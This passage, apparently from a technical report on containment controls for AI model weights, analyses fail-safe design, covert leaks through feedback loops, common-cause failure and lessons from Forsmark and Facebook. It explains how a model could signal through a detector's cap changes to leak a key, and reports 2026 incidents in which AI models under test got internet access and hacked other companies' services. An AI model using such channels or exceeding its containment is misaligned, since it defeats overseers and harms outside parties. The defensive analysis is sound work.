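A simpler remedy is a fallback that satisfies every rule. The three barriers in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) stay compatible because an input of zero always satisfies all of them. Closing a server's link, the obvious equivalent, would break the logging rule, which requires the server to send something.

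Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this difference precise in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a property as a set of possible runs of a program. A *safety property* rules out something bad, and a run that violates it does so at a definite moment, after which nothing can repair the violation. "No file leaves without a signature" is an example. A *liveness property* requires something good to happen eventually, such as "every signed file eventually leaves", and it can still be satisfied however the run has begun.

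When modules can each veto, their combination allows only the runs that all of them permit. The overlap of several safety properties is also a safety property, so each module's bans still hold. Alpern and Schneider show that the overlap of liveness properties need not be a liveness property. For example, "the link eventually stays open for good" and "the link eventually stays closed for good" are each achievable from any starting point, but no run satisfies both.

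A system can obey every ban and still do nothing useful. Lamport notes in the tutorial *Liveness* that a program in which no process ever enters its critical section trivially obeys the rule that two processes must never be in their critical sections at the same time. Similarly, a server that never sends anything leaks no files. *Handling Control System Uncertainty* (2026) includes a simulated object that stays safe but never reaches its target. If progress towards the target is also a strict rule, the controller may have no solution that satisfies both rules, so the usual method keeps the safety rule strict and relaxes the progress rule. A governance loop needs a similar order of priority. For instance, if the log buffer fills up, the server could stop its work while the cap stays in force.

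Replacing "eventually" with a deadline also helps. Watching for a finite time can't establish that a file will never leave, but a module with a timer can detect that it hasn't left within 48 hours. "Every signed file leaves within 48 hours of its arrival" is therefore a safety property, which a module can check. The deadline also makes contradictions easier to find, because it is compatible with a 24-hour hold but not with a 72-hour one.

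*Deadlock*, in which two steps each wait for the other, is a common reason why nothing happens. To find deadlocks, the designer can list what each recovery step needs, then what each of those things needs, and look for a chain that leads back to its start.

| Recovery step | What it needs | Problem when the link is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen the link | Signatures from two key-holders on a fresh challenge | The challenge travels over the closed link |
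| Renew the chip licence | A message from the licensing authority | The message travels over the closed link |
| Replace the list of destinations | Two people at the rack | The door lock checks badges over the closed link |
| Release a held file | The module's timer and one key-holder | The file can't leave until the link reopens |

The first row is a deadlock, like real outages in which a fault also locked out the people repairing it. The next two rows become deadlocks if reopening the link depends on the chips or on somebody entering the room. The last row only causes a delay. A separate line for challenges and signatures would prevent the deadlock in the first row, as long as the server can't use that line.

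### Leaks that appear when components are connected

Combining two components can create a leak even if neither leaks alone. The leak may show no symptoms, whereas modules that block one another cause a visible stoppage.

Consider an encryption device with two secret inputs, A and B, and a random key K. It publishes A ⊕ B ⊕ K, where ⊕ gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones, and sends K to an authorised recipient over a secret line. Because K is random, the published bits reveal nothing. Now somebody connects the secret line back to input B. Then B equals K, and the device publishes

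A ⊕ K ⊕ K = A.

The secret is now public, although nobody has changed the device.

*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) analyses a subtler case devised by Daryl McCullough. Each of two machines receives secret messages and passes them on. When a public "cancel" command arrives, a machine that holds no message may publicly answer "nothing to cancel", and McLean supposes it does so half the time. If the machine passes messages on fast enough, it is practically always empty, so its answers don't depend on whether any message came.

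The designer then connects the machines in a circle. A secret message keeps passing around, so one of the machines is always holding the message and can't give the answer.

| Public answers | No secret message | Secret message in the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Neither machine | 25% | 50% |
| First machine only | 25% | 25% |
| Second machine only | 25% | 25% |
| Both machines | 25% | 0% |

An observer who sees both answers knows that there was no secret message. A hidden program on the secret side can therefore leak data by sending or withholding messages. McLean puts the capacity at about 0.17 bits per use, though his percentages give 0.16. Leaks of this kind are more dangerous to keys than to weights. At a thousand uses a second, a 256-bit signing key would leak in under two seconds, but 1 TB of weights would take nearly 1,600 years.

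The cause is feedback, where the second of two connected systems also sends output back to the first. McLean shows that several definitions of secrecy survive when one system passes its output to the next without feedback, but that some of them fail with it. Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that one such definition, non-interference, always survives connection without feedback, and gave a method that preserves it with feedback. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, had proposed a different definition, restrictiveness, which holds for a whole system if it holds for each part.

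A governance loop always contains feedback, because the detector's findings change the restrictions, which change what the detector observes next. If the detector lowers the cap when traffic looks suspicious and restores it automatically a second later, the model can signal to an outside observer by making its traffic look suspicious or innocent. At one bit per second, it could send a 256-bit key in just over four minutes. Neither a fixed cap nor a detector that only alerts staff would create this channel. Requiring a person to restore the cap makes the channel far slower.

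Two programs can each satisfy a secrecy condition and still leak when they run in parallel. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found this in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* for a condition that several practical code-checking tools enforce.

### What each module assumes

In the encryption example, the device was secure only if input B didn't depend on K. An *assume-guarantee contract* records such conditions by stating what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. In the version McLean describes, from Martin Abadi and Leslie Lamport, a component meets its contract in any run where it keeps the guarantee or its surroundings have broken the assumption. Somebody therefore has to make sure each assumption holds, and adding a module can break an assumption that used to hold.

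| Module | Assumption | What another part could do to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | All traffic passes through it | Send logs over a separate line |
| Delay | Each transfer arrives whole | Split files into small pieces first |
| Signed approval | The description of the file is true | Let the server write the description |
| Detector | The traffic is readable | Encrypt the traffic first |

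The last row depends only on the order of the modules. For example, a detector that reads content has to come before the SL5 draft's paired encryption devices.

Contracts can also depend on each other. Suppose the throttle keeps its cap as long as the rules memory stays locked, and the memory stays locked as long as the throttle blocks remote commands to unlock it. Each guarantee holds if the other does, but both could still fail together. To rule this out, the designer has to show that both hold at the start and that each holds at the next step if the other has held so far.

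This reasoning works for bans such as the cap on outgoing data, but McLean explains why it doesn't carry over directly to leaks. A system in which any public output can occur with any secret input reveals nothing about its secrets. If an engineer narrows the design so that each public output repeats the previous secret input, the new system publishes all its secrets. It still obeys every ban that the old one obeyed, because each of its runs was also possible in the old system. Secrecy depends on which other runs were possible, so a contract about single runs can't express it.

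Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993), in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems*, adapted contracts to deal with leaks. They argued that definitions of secrecy that hold under every possible connection may restrict the components too much, and based their own conditions on how the components are actually connected. In the example loop, this approach would avoid unnecessary restrictions, but the designer would have to repeat the check whenever somebody adds a cable.

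## Plan for component failure and trace how it spreads

The conditions in a module's contract can also stop holding because a part breaks. A failed power supply can change how modules affect one another as much as a new cable does, but nobody can repeat the check before the change happens. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what each module will do when it breaks, and work out what else will stop working with it.

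### Failing closed and failing open

With one throttle guarding 1 TB of weights, failing closed is clearly better than failing open, even though it stops the server's users from working. Failing closed becomes much more disruptive when there are many parts.

Take the off-switch design with thousands of security blocks on each chip, for which *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives 10,000 as an example. Suppose each block wrongly locks with a probability of one in a million a year, and a single locked block makes the chip useless. The chance of losing a given chip within a year is

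1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01.

An operator with 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 of them a year. To bring that down to ten, the manufacturer would have to make each block a hundred times more reliable or design the chip to work around a few dead areas. A block that fails open does much less damage, because the other 9,999 still work. A link with only one throttle has no backup if that throttle fails open.

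Open failures are also harder to find. When a module fails closed, somebody complains within minutes, but one that fails open can stay broken until a test or a theft reveals the fault. A module can also get stuck at its last setting. A throttle with a dead control input may correctly hold the link at 10 MB/s for years, then fail to close when the detector signals it to.

The safest closed state needs no power or signal to take effect, as with a switch that disconnects the link when its current stops. A relay that needs a pulse of current to disconnect would leave the link connected in a power cut. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) describes the same preference at Sandia National Laboratories, where designers must make safety-critical features passive and fail-safe.

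Some parts of the loop shouldn't fail closed. The server room lock, for example, has to let people out in a fire. If a power cut releases it in both directions, anyone can get in, so the rack needs its own lock.

### Weak links and strong links

A part that fails closed is useful only if it fails before the protection around it does. Nuclear weapon designers have worked on this problem for decades, because a weapon in a burning aircraft must become harmless before its locks melt.

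According to *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998), engineers of early American nuclear weapons assumed that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuits, and that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. Some of these assumptions had no technical basis. Charred insulation and circuit boards behave unpredictably, and a short circuit can cause further faults.

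The later approach puts the critical parts behind a barrier that blocks electrical energy except through rugged switches called *strong links*. Each switch lets energy through only after it receives its own pattern of signals, often 24 steps long, and most lock if a step is wrong. A weapon generally has two strong links of different types in series, so that one kind of damage is less likely to defeat both.

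No switch survives every fire, so the designers add a *weak link*, a component that the weapon needs to detonate and that is built to fail at a lower temperature than the strong links. A common choice is the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators, made from materials that melt early. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, calls this the "thermal race" and compares it to one between an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock.

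The weak link can fail after the strong link if it is in a cooler spot. In the first strong-link designs, from about 1973, the capacitor that served as the weak link was not always near the strong links, and Plummer and Greenwood report that local hot spots could compromise a strong link first. In a later design the two were almost inseparable, because the strong link moved a small explosive pellet into line between the detonator and the main charge, and that pellet was the weak link.

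### The probability of loss of assured safety

Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2007), in *Effect of Delayed Link Failure on Probability of Loss of Assured Safety*, studied how to calculate the chance that the race goes the wrong way. The *probability of loss of assured safety*, or PLOAS, is the chance that, in a specified accident, the strong links fail before the weak links have disabled the system. It isn't the chance of a detonation, because a failed strong link need not let the weapon operate. For one weak and one strong link,

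PLOAS = ∫ [1 − W(t)] dS(t),

where W(t) and S(t) are the chances that the weak and the strong link have failed by time t. The integral goes through every moment at which the strong link might fail and adds up the chance that the weak link is still working.

In Helton and colleagues' hypothetical example, two weak links fail at around 310 °C and two strong links at around 560 °C. Each link has its own heating curve, and safety is lost if both strong links fail before either weak one. The researchers then added short delays between a link reaching its failure temperature and failing.

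| Delay before weak links fail | Delay before strong links fail | PLOAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.6 in a million |
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 1.8 in a trillion |
| 2 minutes | 1 minute | 4.4 in a thousand |

Swapping the two delays changes the result by a factor of more than two billion.

The separate heating curves matter just as much. If one weak and one strong link were always equally hot, the 250-degree gap would be almost 13 times the combined standard deviation (8 °C for weak links and 18 °C for strong ones). On a bell curve, the chance of the strong link failing first would be less than one in 10³⁶. A bell curve is unreliable that far from its centre, and *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems* (Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry, 2013) warns that unlimited tails have caused serious errors in important analyses. But the comparison shows that practically all of the 1.6 in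 a million comes from the links being at different temperatures.

The result also depends on how the links are connected. Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry give formulas for identical links, which they use to check their software. With one weak and one strong link, PLOAS is one half. With two of each, it is one in six if safety is lost only when both strong links fail before either weak one. With the same four links, PLOAS rises to five in six if one failed strong link is enough to let energy in and both weak links have to fail to disable the weapon.

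Past accidents provide little evidence of how well this works. None of the 32 American nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980 caused a nuclear detonation, but most of those that Plummer and Greenwood describe happened before strong links existed. Since 1968, the requirement has been that an accident have at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear detonation. Wolfgang explains that designers meet it with two subsystems, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, because testing a single one-in-a-million part would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts. The one-in-a-million figure therefore assumes that the two subsystems fail independently.

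### A weak link for the throttle

The same idea can protect the example loop from a drop in supply voltage. Suppose the throttle normally runs at 3.3 volts and its counter becomes unreliable below 2.7 volts. The designer could choose a network transmitter that shuts down below 3.0 volts and connect it to the same supply. If the voltage falls, the link shuts off before the counter can stick at its maximum.

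This reverses the usual advice to give every part its own supply. Separate supplies are right for two modules that back each other up, but a weak link has to be exposed to the same hazards as the part it protects. If the transmitter had its own supply, it would keep sending while the throttle failed. Similarly, a thermal cut-out for the throttle belongs on the throttle's own circuit board.

A weapon's weak link must fail permanently, but the transmitter only has to stay off until someone resets it. If it could restart without a reset, it could switch on and off as the voltage changed. These measures don't protect against a thief with a stolen key, who doesn't need to heat anything or lower the voltage.

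### Building the dependency table

For the rest of the loop, the designer needs to know which parts would fail together. A dependency table lists the modules down the side and what they rely on, taken from their specifications, across the top. The table below describes a plausible first installation of the example loop. The *control line* is the separate line that carries alarms, heartbeats and signatures.

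| Module | Power | Clock | Network | Signing keys | Firmware supplier | Detector | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Supply A | Own | Control line | Two of three link keys | X | For a full stop | To reopen |
| Delay | Supply A | Own | Control line | None | X | None | To cancel |
| Read-only rules | Supply A | None | None | None | Y | None | To replace the chip |
| Signed approval | Supply B | Time server | Control line | Release key | X | None | To sign |

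The designer assumes that one item has failed, then works out which modules stop working, whether each fails open or closed, and what else depended on them. The designer keeps tracing until no new effects appear, then does the same for the next item. Engineers call this *failure modes and effects analysis*. A *fault tree* works backward from an unwanted event, such as the weights getting out, to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Donnell reports that Sandia uses both methods, and that it uses fault trees mainly to find single faults and occasionally pairs.

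The items across the top have dependencies too. The time server may depend on the control line, and staff may depend on a telephone system that runs on supply B. These second-level dependencies are easy to leave out, and they caused much of the damage in both accidents described below.

### Power, and the Forsmark incident

Suppose supply A fails while the server keeps running on another supply. The throttle, the delay and the circuits that apply the fixed rules all stop. If outgoing data can't pass through an unpowered throttle, the link closes and the weights are safe. But some network devices contain a bypass relay, which joins the input to the output in a power cut so that a dead device doesn't cut off its owner's network. If the throttle had one, the link would go back to 100 Gbit/s, and a thief could copy all the weights in 80 seconds. The detector might detect the theft, but the throttle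 would have no power to carry out its command to close the link.

Giving each module its own power supply may not prevent several from failing together. At Forsmark 1, a Swedish nuclear reactor, one disturbance disabled half of the parallel supplies.

On 25 July 2006, during maintenance in the 400 kV switchyard outside the plant, someone opened a disconnector that was carrying current. According to the European Nuclear Society, this caused an arc and a short circuit between two phases. The reactor shut down automatically, as intended. Modern Power Systems reports that the operators found the switchyard's protection had not worked as specified, so the disturbance entering the plant was larger than expected.

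Inside, the safety equipment had four parallel divisions, each with an uninterruptible power supply that converted current from the grid to charge batteries and converted it back to feed the equipment. The disturbance knocked out two of the four supplies. Diesel generators should have taken over in those two divisions, but they couldn't deliver power without their speed sensors, which ran on the failed supplies. Half of the internal 500-volt grid had no power for about 22 minutes, until staff switched it over by hand.

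In two of the four divisions, the diesels depended on the batteries, so what looked like two layers of protection against losing the grid could fail together. The same failure also cut off information that the staff needed. According to an event report reproduced by the Laka Foundation, the control room lost many of its readings. These included the positions of the control rods, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

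The remaining two divisions provided more than enough cooling, and the Swedish nuclear regulator's *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (SKI, 2007) confirms that no radioactive material escaped. The incident was still rated level 2 on the seven-level international scale, one level higher than its direct consequences justified, because of the common-cause failure.

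Nord Pool (2006) published the regulator's conditions for restarting the plant, which address the kinds of dependencies that a dependency table would list. The operator had to make the battery-backed network withstand voltage surges, secure the electrical supply from the diesel generators, keep the control-room displays working through a power failure, and make a nearby gas turbine controllable from the control room. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of Country Regulatory Response to the Forsmark-1 Event 25 July 2006* (2011) warns that other nuclear plants could have the same weaknesses.

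If supplies A and B in the example loop plug into the same building circuit, the designer should trace the effects of a surge as well as a power cut, because a backup battery may not protect equipment from too much voltage. The screen staff use to follow an alarm should have a supply that doesn't depend on A or B.

### Clocks

The throttle and the delay each have their own clock, so a fault in one clock doesn't affect the other module. If the throttle's clock runs at double speed, the cap doubles to 20 MB/s. During an eight-hour response, 576 GB then leaks instead of 288 GB, but the response still stops the copy before it finishes.

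Approvals expire after a set period, so a faulty time server can make the module fail closed or open. If the server's time jumps forward, the module rejects new approvals as out of date and fails closed. If the time jumps back a week, an unused approval that expired during that week becomes valid again, and the module fails open. The module could store the latest time it has received and refuse anything earlier, but after a forward jump it would also refuse the correct time until somebody reset it at the rack.

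### The control line, and Facebook's outage

If the control line breaks, the heartbeats stop and the throttle closes the link, as the designer intended. But the break also causes the deadlock that the separate line was meant to prevent, because the key-holders can't send the signatures that would reopen the link and the staff can't see the detector's readings.

Facebook had this problem on a large scale on 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance on its *backbone*, the network that links its data centres. According to Facebook (2021), an engineer's command meant to check available capacity disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook had a tool for blocking dangerous commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

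A protective rule then made things worse. Facebook's smaller sites run the servers that translate its web names into network addresses. If one of these sites can't reach the data centres, it stops announcing its servers to the rest of the internet. That works when one site has a bad connection, because users can go to a healthy one. This time every site lost its connection at once, so they all stopped announcing their servers. The servers were still running, but nobody could reach them. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* says that from outside it was as if someone had "pulled the cables" from the data centres.

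The engineers who had to repair this relied on the same systems that had failed. Their normal network access and the separate emergency access were both down, and many of their internal tools had stopped working because they too relied on the address servers. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where strong physical security made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to change. It concluded that better daily security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is reasonable for a social network, though a hospital might decide differently.

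Under each site's rule, a failed connection counted as evidence that something was wrong with the site. This was usually right when one site lost its connection, but when they all did at once, the shared backbone was the more likely cause, and withdrawing couldn't help anyone. A rule that kept a few sites online regardless of their readings would have left the addresses reachable, although the services behind them would still have been down.

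Copying that remedy into a governance loop would be a mistake. If all of the server's modules lose their heartbeats together, the control line has probably failed, but a thief could also have cut it, so the link should still close. The operators can copy the attention to repair by keeping a second route to the modules that doesn't share switches, login systems or name servers with the first. A keypad at the rack that accepts the key-holders' signatures directly would be enough.

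Facebook also had to restart carefully. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and turning everything on at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The engineers brought the load back gradually, as they had practised in drills, although no drill had covered the loss of the whole backbone.

The example loop also has a restart problem. Suppose the server normally sends 2 MB/s and queues everything while the link is closed from Friday evening to Monday morning. After 64 hours, the queue holds 461 GB. At the 10 MB/s cap, with new data still arriving, it takes 16 hours to clear. The detector can't distinguish 16 hours of traffic at the cap from theft of the weights, so it closes the link again. Setting the detector to allow the backlog could hide a theft during those 16 hours. It would be safer to copy the queue onto disks, check them,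 and reopen the link with an empty queue.

### Keys and shared roots of trust

Two of three key-holders must sign to reopen the link, so it can still be reopened if one key is lost, but not if a fire destroys the safe where two of them keep their cards. The designer should record where each key is kept and who made the device that holds it, because if all three devices use the same flawed chip, one thief can exploit the flaw to steal every key.

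Losing a key can also stop more than one server. If the authority that licenses AI chips lost its key and couldn't sign new licences, every chip would stop when its licence ran out. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) points out that owners who had saved up licences could keep running their chips during such a halt. Refusing early renewals would keep shutdowns quick but also remove this reserve.

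Every key depends on a *root of trust*, the chip or key that the other checks rely on without verifying. Two checks with the same root are less independent than they look. This affects *attestation*, in which a machine signs a statement about the hardware and software it is running. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that researchers had extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD processor systems and could use them to undermine the attestation of Nvidia GPUs that relied on those processors.

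### Firmware

Supplier X wrote the firmware for the throttle, the delay and the signature check. If its next update contained a bug that made all three accept any signature, a thief without a key could release a held file once its timer ran out, and reopen the link after every alarm. Two earlier decisions would limit the damage. Reopening the link only restores the 10 MB/s cap, and the list of destinations is on a chip from supplier Y.

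The operators will want to go back to the old firmware at once, but the modules' minimum version number may prevent it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* rates such rollback protection as highly important, but it also locks in a faulty update. A sensible compromise is to update one module at a time and raise the minimum version only after the new firmware has run for a few weeks. An attacker could still reinstall the old version during those weeks, so the operators should skip the wait when an update fixes a known security flaw.

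### The detector

If the detector crashes, its heartbeat stops and the link closes. A loose cable between the link and the detector is more dangerous. The detector keeps running and sending heartbeats, but it receives no traffic, so it reports nothing unusual and a thief has the full 28 hours.

The throttle already counts the bytes that pass through it, so the designer can have the detector send its own count with each heartbeat and close the link if the two counts differ. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* suggests a similar check for AI chips, using redundant usage meters to make physical tampering harder. In the example loop, comparing the counts would catch a loose cable, but not a detector that receives the traffic but fails to detect a theft.

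### Staff and contractors

Every row of the table has an entry under staff, and all four entries may refer to the same engineer. If she is asleep or ill, the example loop mostly fails closed. Held files stay held because nobody signs for them, and the detector can close the link without her. Too many false alarms are a greater risk. After the tenth harmless power dip in a month, key-holders may start signing to reopen the link without checking what happened, so minor faults in the power column would weaken the signature check.

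The staff column should also include people from outside the organization. In August 2026, Meta blamed a testing contractor, Irregular, for misconfiguring an evaluation and giving one of Meta's AI models internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's service, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Irregular told Reuters that this was the same evaluation issue as before. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also links breaches by Anthropic and OpenAI models to Irregular, though according to other accounts OpenAI's happened in an internal test. A news summary on the jobs site Simplify also names Google, but this is much weaker evidence than Meta's own statement.

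In the tests that Irregular ran, these developers' containment depended on the same contractor, even though the developers compete with one another and train their own models. The breaches therefore shouldn't count as separate measurements of how often containment fails, since they may largely reflect one mistake.

A contractor who visits the example server for two weeks a year may not appear in its dependency table. If the same firm installed the throttle, checks the detector and configures the test network, one misunderstanding could affect all three. The operator could keep its own physical barrier between any contractor's test network and the internet, so that two organisations would have to make a mistake before a model got out.

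## Calculate the gain when failures are accidental

The weights are safer if two organisations have to make a mistake before a model gets out than if only one does. The gain could be twofold or a thousandfold, depending on how often the two mistakes coincide. The methods below calculate it for accidents such as breakdowns, bugs and typing errors.

### Layers of protection analysis

Chemical engineers developed *layers of protection analysis* in the 1990s for plants where several devices guard against the same disaster. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence at a time, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies by each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD):

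frequency of harm = frequency of starting event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ.

A layer counts only if it is independent, effective and open to audit. It is independent if neither the starting event nor another layer's failure makes it more likely to fail. It is effective if it can stop the harm by itself, in time. It is open to audit if somebody can inspect and test it to confirm its probability of failure on demand (PFD).

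Suppose an engineer at the example server misconfigures a backup job about twice a year, and the job starts sending the weights to an outside address. (All the figures for this server are invented.) The read-only rules, which block unlisted addresses, fail one time in 100. The hold on large transfers fails one time in 20, when a key-holder signs for the file by mistake.

The throttle can't stop the copy without the detector, and the detector is too slow without the throttle, so the two make one layer, which fails if any part of it fails. If the detector misses 5 per cent of such transfers, and the throttle and the switch that closes the link each fail 1 per cent of the time, the layer's PFD is

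1 − (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.07.

With all three layers, the weights get out 2 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.00007 times a year, or once in about 14,000 years. But if the engineer who set up the backup also signs releases, she will believe the file is legitimate and sign, so the hold won't stop it. If the wrong address is on the approved list, the rules won't stop it either.

| Address | Who signs | Layers that count | Weights get out |
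|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted | Somebody else | Rules; hold; capped link with detector | Once in 14,000 years |
| Unlisted | The same engineer | Rules; capped link with detector | Once in 700 years |
| Listed | The same engineer | Capped link with detector | Once in 7 years |

In the second row, the rules alone would let the weights out once in 50 years, so the loop is 14 times better than its best layer. In the third row, the loop is no better than its best layer.

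### The floor under the product

Four modules that each fail once in 100 demands would, if independent, all fail together once in

100⁴ = 100 million demands.

Nobody could confirm that figure by testing. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a tester has to see a system handle about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that it fails at most once in 1,000. The same confidence in a rate of one in 100 million would take proportionally more, about 460 million demands, or 875 years at one a minute. Butler and Finelli likewise argue, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that at extreme levels of reliability no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

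The *beta-factor model* is the simplest correction. It assumes that a share β of each module's failures comes from causes that disable every module at once. For n modules that each fail with probability p,

P(all fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ.

The first term doesn't shrink as n grows. With β at 5 per cent and p at 1 per cent, it is 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000. The four modules are therefore only 20 times better than one, and their combined failure probability is 50,000 times what the multiplication gave.

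| β | Gain from two modules | From three | From four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 1% | 50 times | 99 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 17 times | 20 times | 20 times |
| 10% | 9 times | 10 times | 10 times |

In this model the gain can't exceed 1/β. When β is 5 per cent, the fourth module adds practically nothing. Two modules with a β of 1 per cent give a larger gain than four with a β of 5 per cent, so it may be better to spend money on separating the modules' power supplies and firmware than on buying more modules.

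For similar pieces of hardware, engineers often start with a β between 1 and 10 per cent and adjust it for how well the equipment is separated. These values are partly judgement, because common-cause failures are too rare for most operators to measure. β can be much higher for software. In one experiment that Littlewood and colleagues review, a second version of a program masked about 70 per cent of the first version's failures. The other 30 per cent got through, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.3 and a gain of just over three.

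The model is crude because it allows a shared cause to disable either every module or only one. The disturbance at Forsmark knocked out two of four power supplies, which fits neither case. The model also takes β as given and doesn't explain why modules with nothing obvious in common would fail together.

### Hard situations

Two teams can build modules without ever speaking to each other, and the modules will still tend to fail together if some situations are harder to handle than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for programs. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails in situation x. In any one situation, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all situations gives

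P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average across situations and Var is the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty varies. The squared average is the figure that assumes independence. The variance comes on top of it, and it is zero only if every situation is equally difficult.

Take two modules that each fail half the time in 1 per cent of situations and 0.5 per cent of the time otherwise. On average, each fails in

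(0.01 × 0.5) + (0.99 × 0.005) = 0.00995

of situations, or about one in 100. Both fail in

(0.01 × 0.5²) + (0.99 × 0.005²) ≈ 0.0025,

which is about 25 times the independent figure of 0.0001. When the first module fails, the situation is probably a hard one, so the second then has a 25 per cent chance of failing as well.

| Modules | All fail, if independent | All fail, with hard situations |
|---|---|---|
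| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 800 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,600 |

After the second module, each further one only halves the risk, because it fails half the time in a hard situation. The designer would do better to make hard situations rarer. If they occurred in 0.1 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent, two modules would fail together in about one case in 3,600, which is less often than four modules fail together at the 1 per cent rate. For the example server, a hard situation might be a faulty job that sends the weights in small pieces during the busiest hours of the day. Moving other heavy traffic to another link would make that job easier to detect.

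In practice nobody knows θ. Littlewood and colleagues point out that measuring it would take a large number of separately written programs for the same task. So although the formula explains why multiplication gives too optimistic an answer, we can't use it to calculate the right one for a particular pair.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) gave the same specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with one another. The students wrote 27 programs to determine from radar readings whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor.

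Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random cases and compared its 241 results per case with those of a well-tested reference program.

Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. That difference is about 100 standard deviations. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

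The mistakes help explain this. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot the case where the angle is 180 degrees when checking whether three points lie on a line. One of the resulting programs failed in 231 cases and another in 37, all of which were among the 231.

In the published counts, an average program failed in 702 of the million cases, and an average pair failed together in 13. If the programs ran in pairs and either one could veto, the second program would make failure 54 times rarer, which corresponds to a β of just under 2 per cent. Squaring the average failure rate predicts only half a case per million, so the true figure was 26 times higher.

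Individual pairs varied widely around that average. Program 8 failed 323 times, and program 20 failed in all of those cases, so adding it to program 8 would have achieved nothing. Program 24 failed 260 times, but never at the same time as any of the nine Virginia programs. The designer of a real loop has only one pair and doesn't know how often its two members will fail together.

### The dispute over the experiment

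Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of writing several versions of a program, and some of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the programmers were students working without a disciplined method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had found very few identical faults.

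Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The UCLA team counted identical faults instead of simultaneous failures, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. UCLA's latest specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA group with 20 programs had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, and one of the critics had worked on that study.

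This is one side's account of the argument, but it is convincing on independence, because none of the UCLA studies it lists had tested for independence. Knight and Leveson did not claim that extra versions are useless. Their reply gives failure rates for three experiments in which the majority of three programs decided the output. The last column below is calculated from the average failure rate.

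| Experiment | One program fails | Majority of three fails | Gain | Majority fails, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.07% | 0.004% | 18 times | 0.00015% |
| NASA | 0.6% | 0.02% | 30 times | 0.011% |
| Kelly, at UCLA | 27% | 20% | 1.4 times | 18% |

Kelly ran only 100 cases and may have picked difficult ones. With such a high failure rate, a vote couldn't have helped much even if the programs had been independent. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three programs in Knight and Leveson's data were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

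Voting can also make errors more likely in hard situations. If 70 per cent of programs get a situation wrong, a majority vote of three gets it wrong 78 per cent of the time. Modules that can each veto don't have this problem, since all must fail before harm gets through.

One of the critics' objections does not apply to containment. Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a vote fails only if the wrong answers agree, because otherwise the voter can detect an error. But when modules can output only "allow" or "block", the only dangerous error is a wrong "allow", so two modules that fail to stop a theft always agree.

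Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models can write extra versions cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions written from one specification. Versions written by the same model may well reflect more shared misconceptions than those written by the 27 students, so anyone who relies on them should measure how often they fail together.

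### When diversity beats independence

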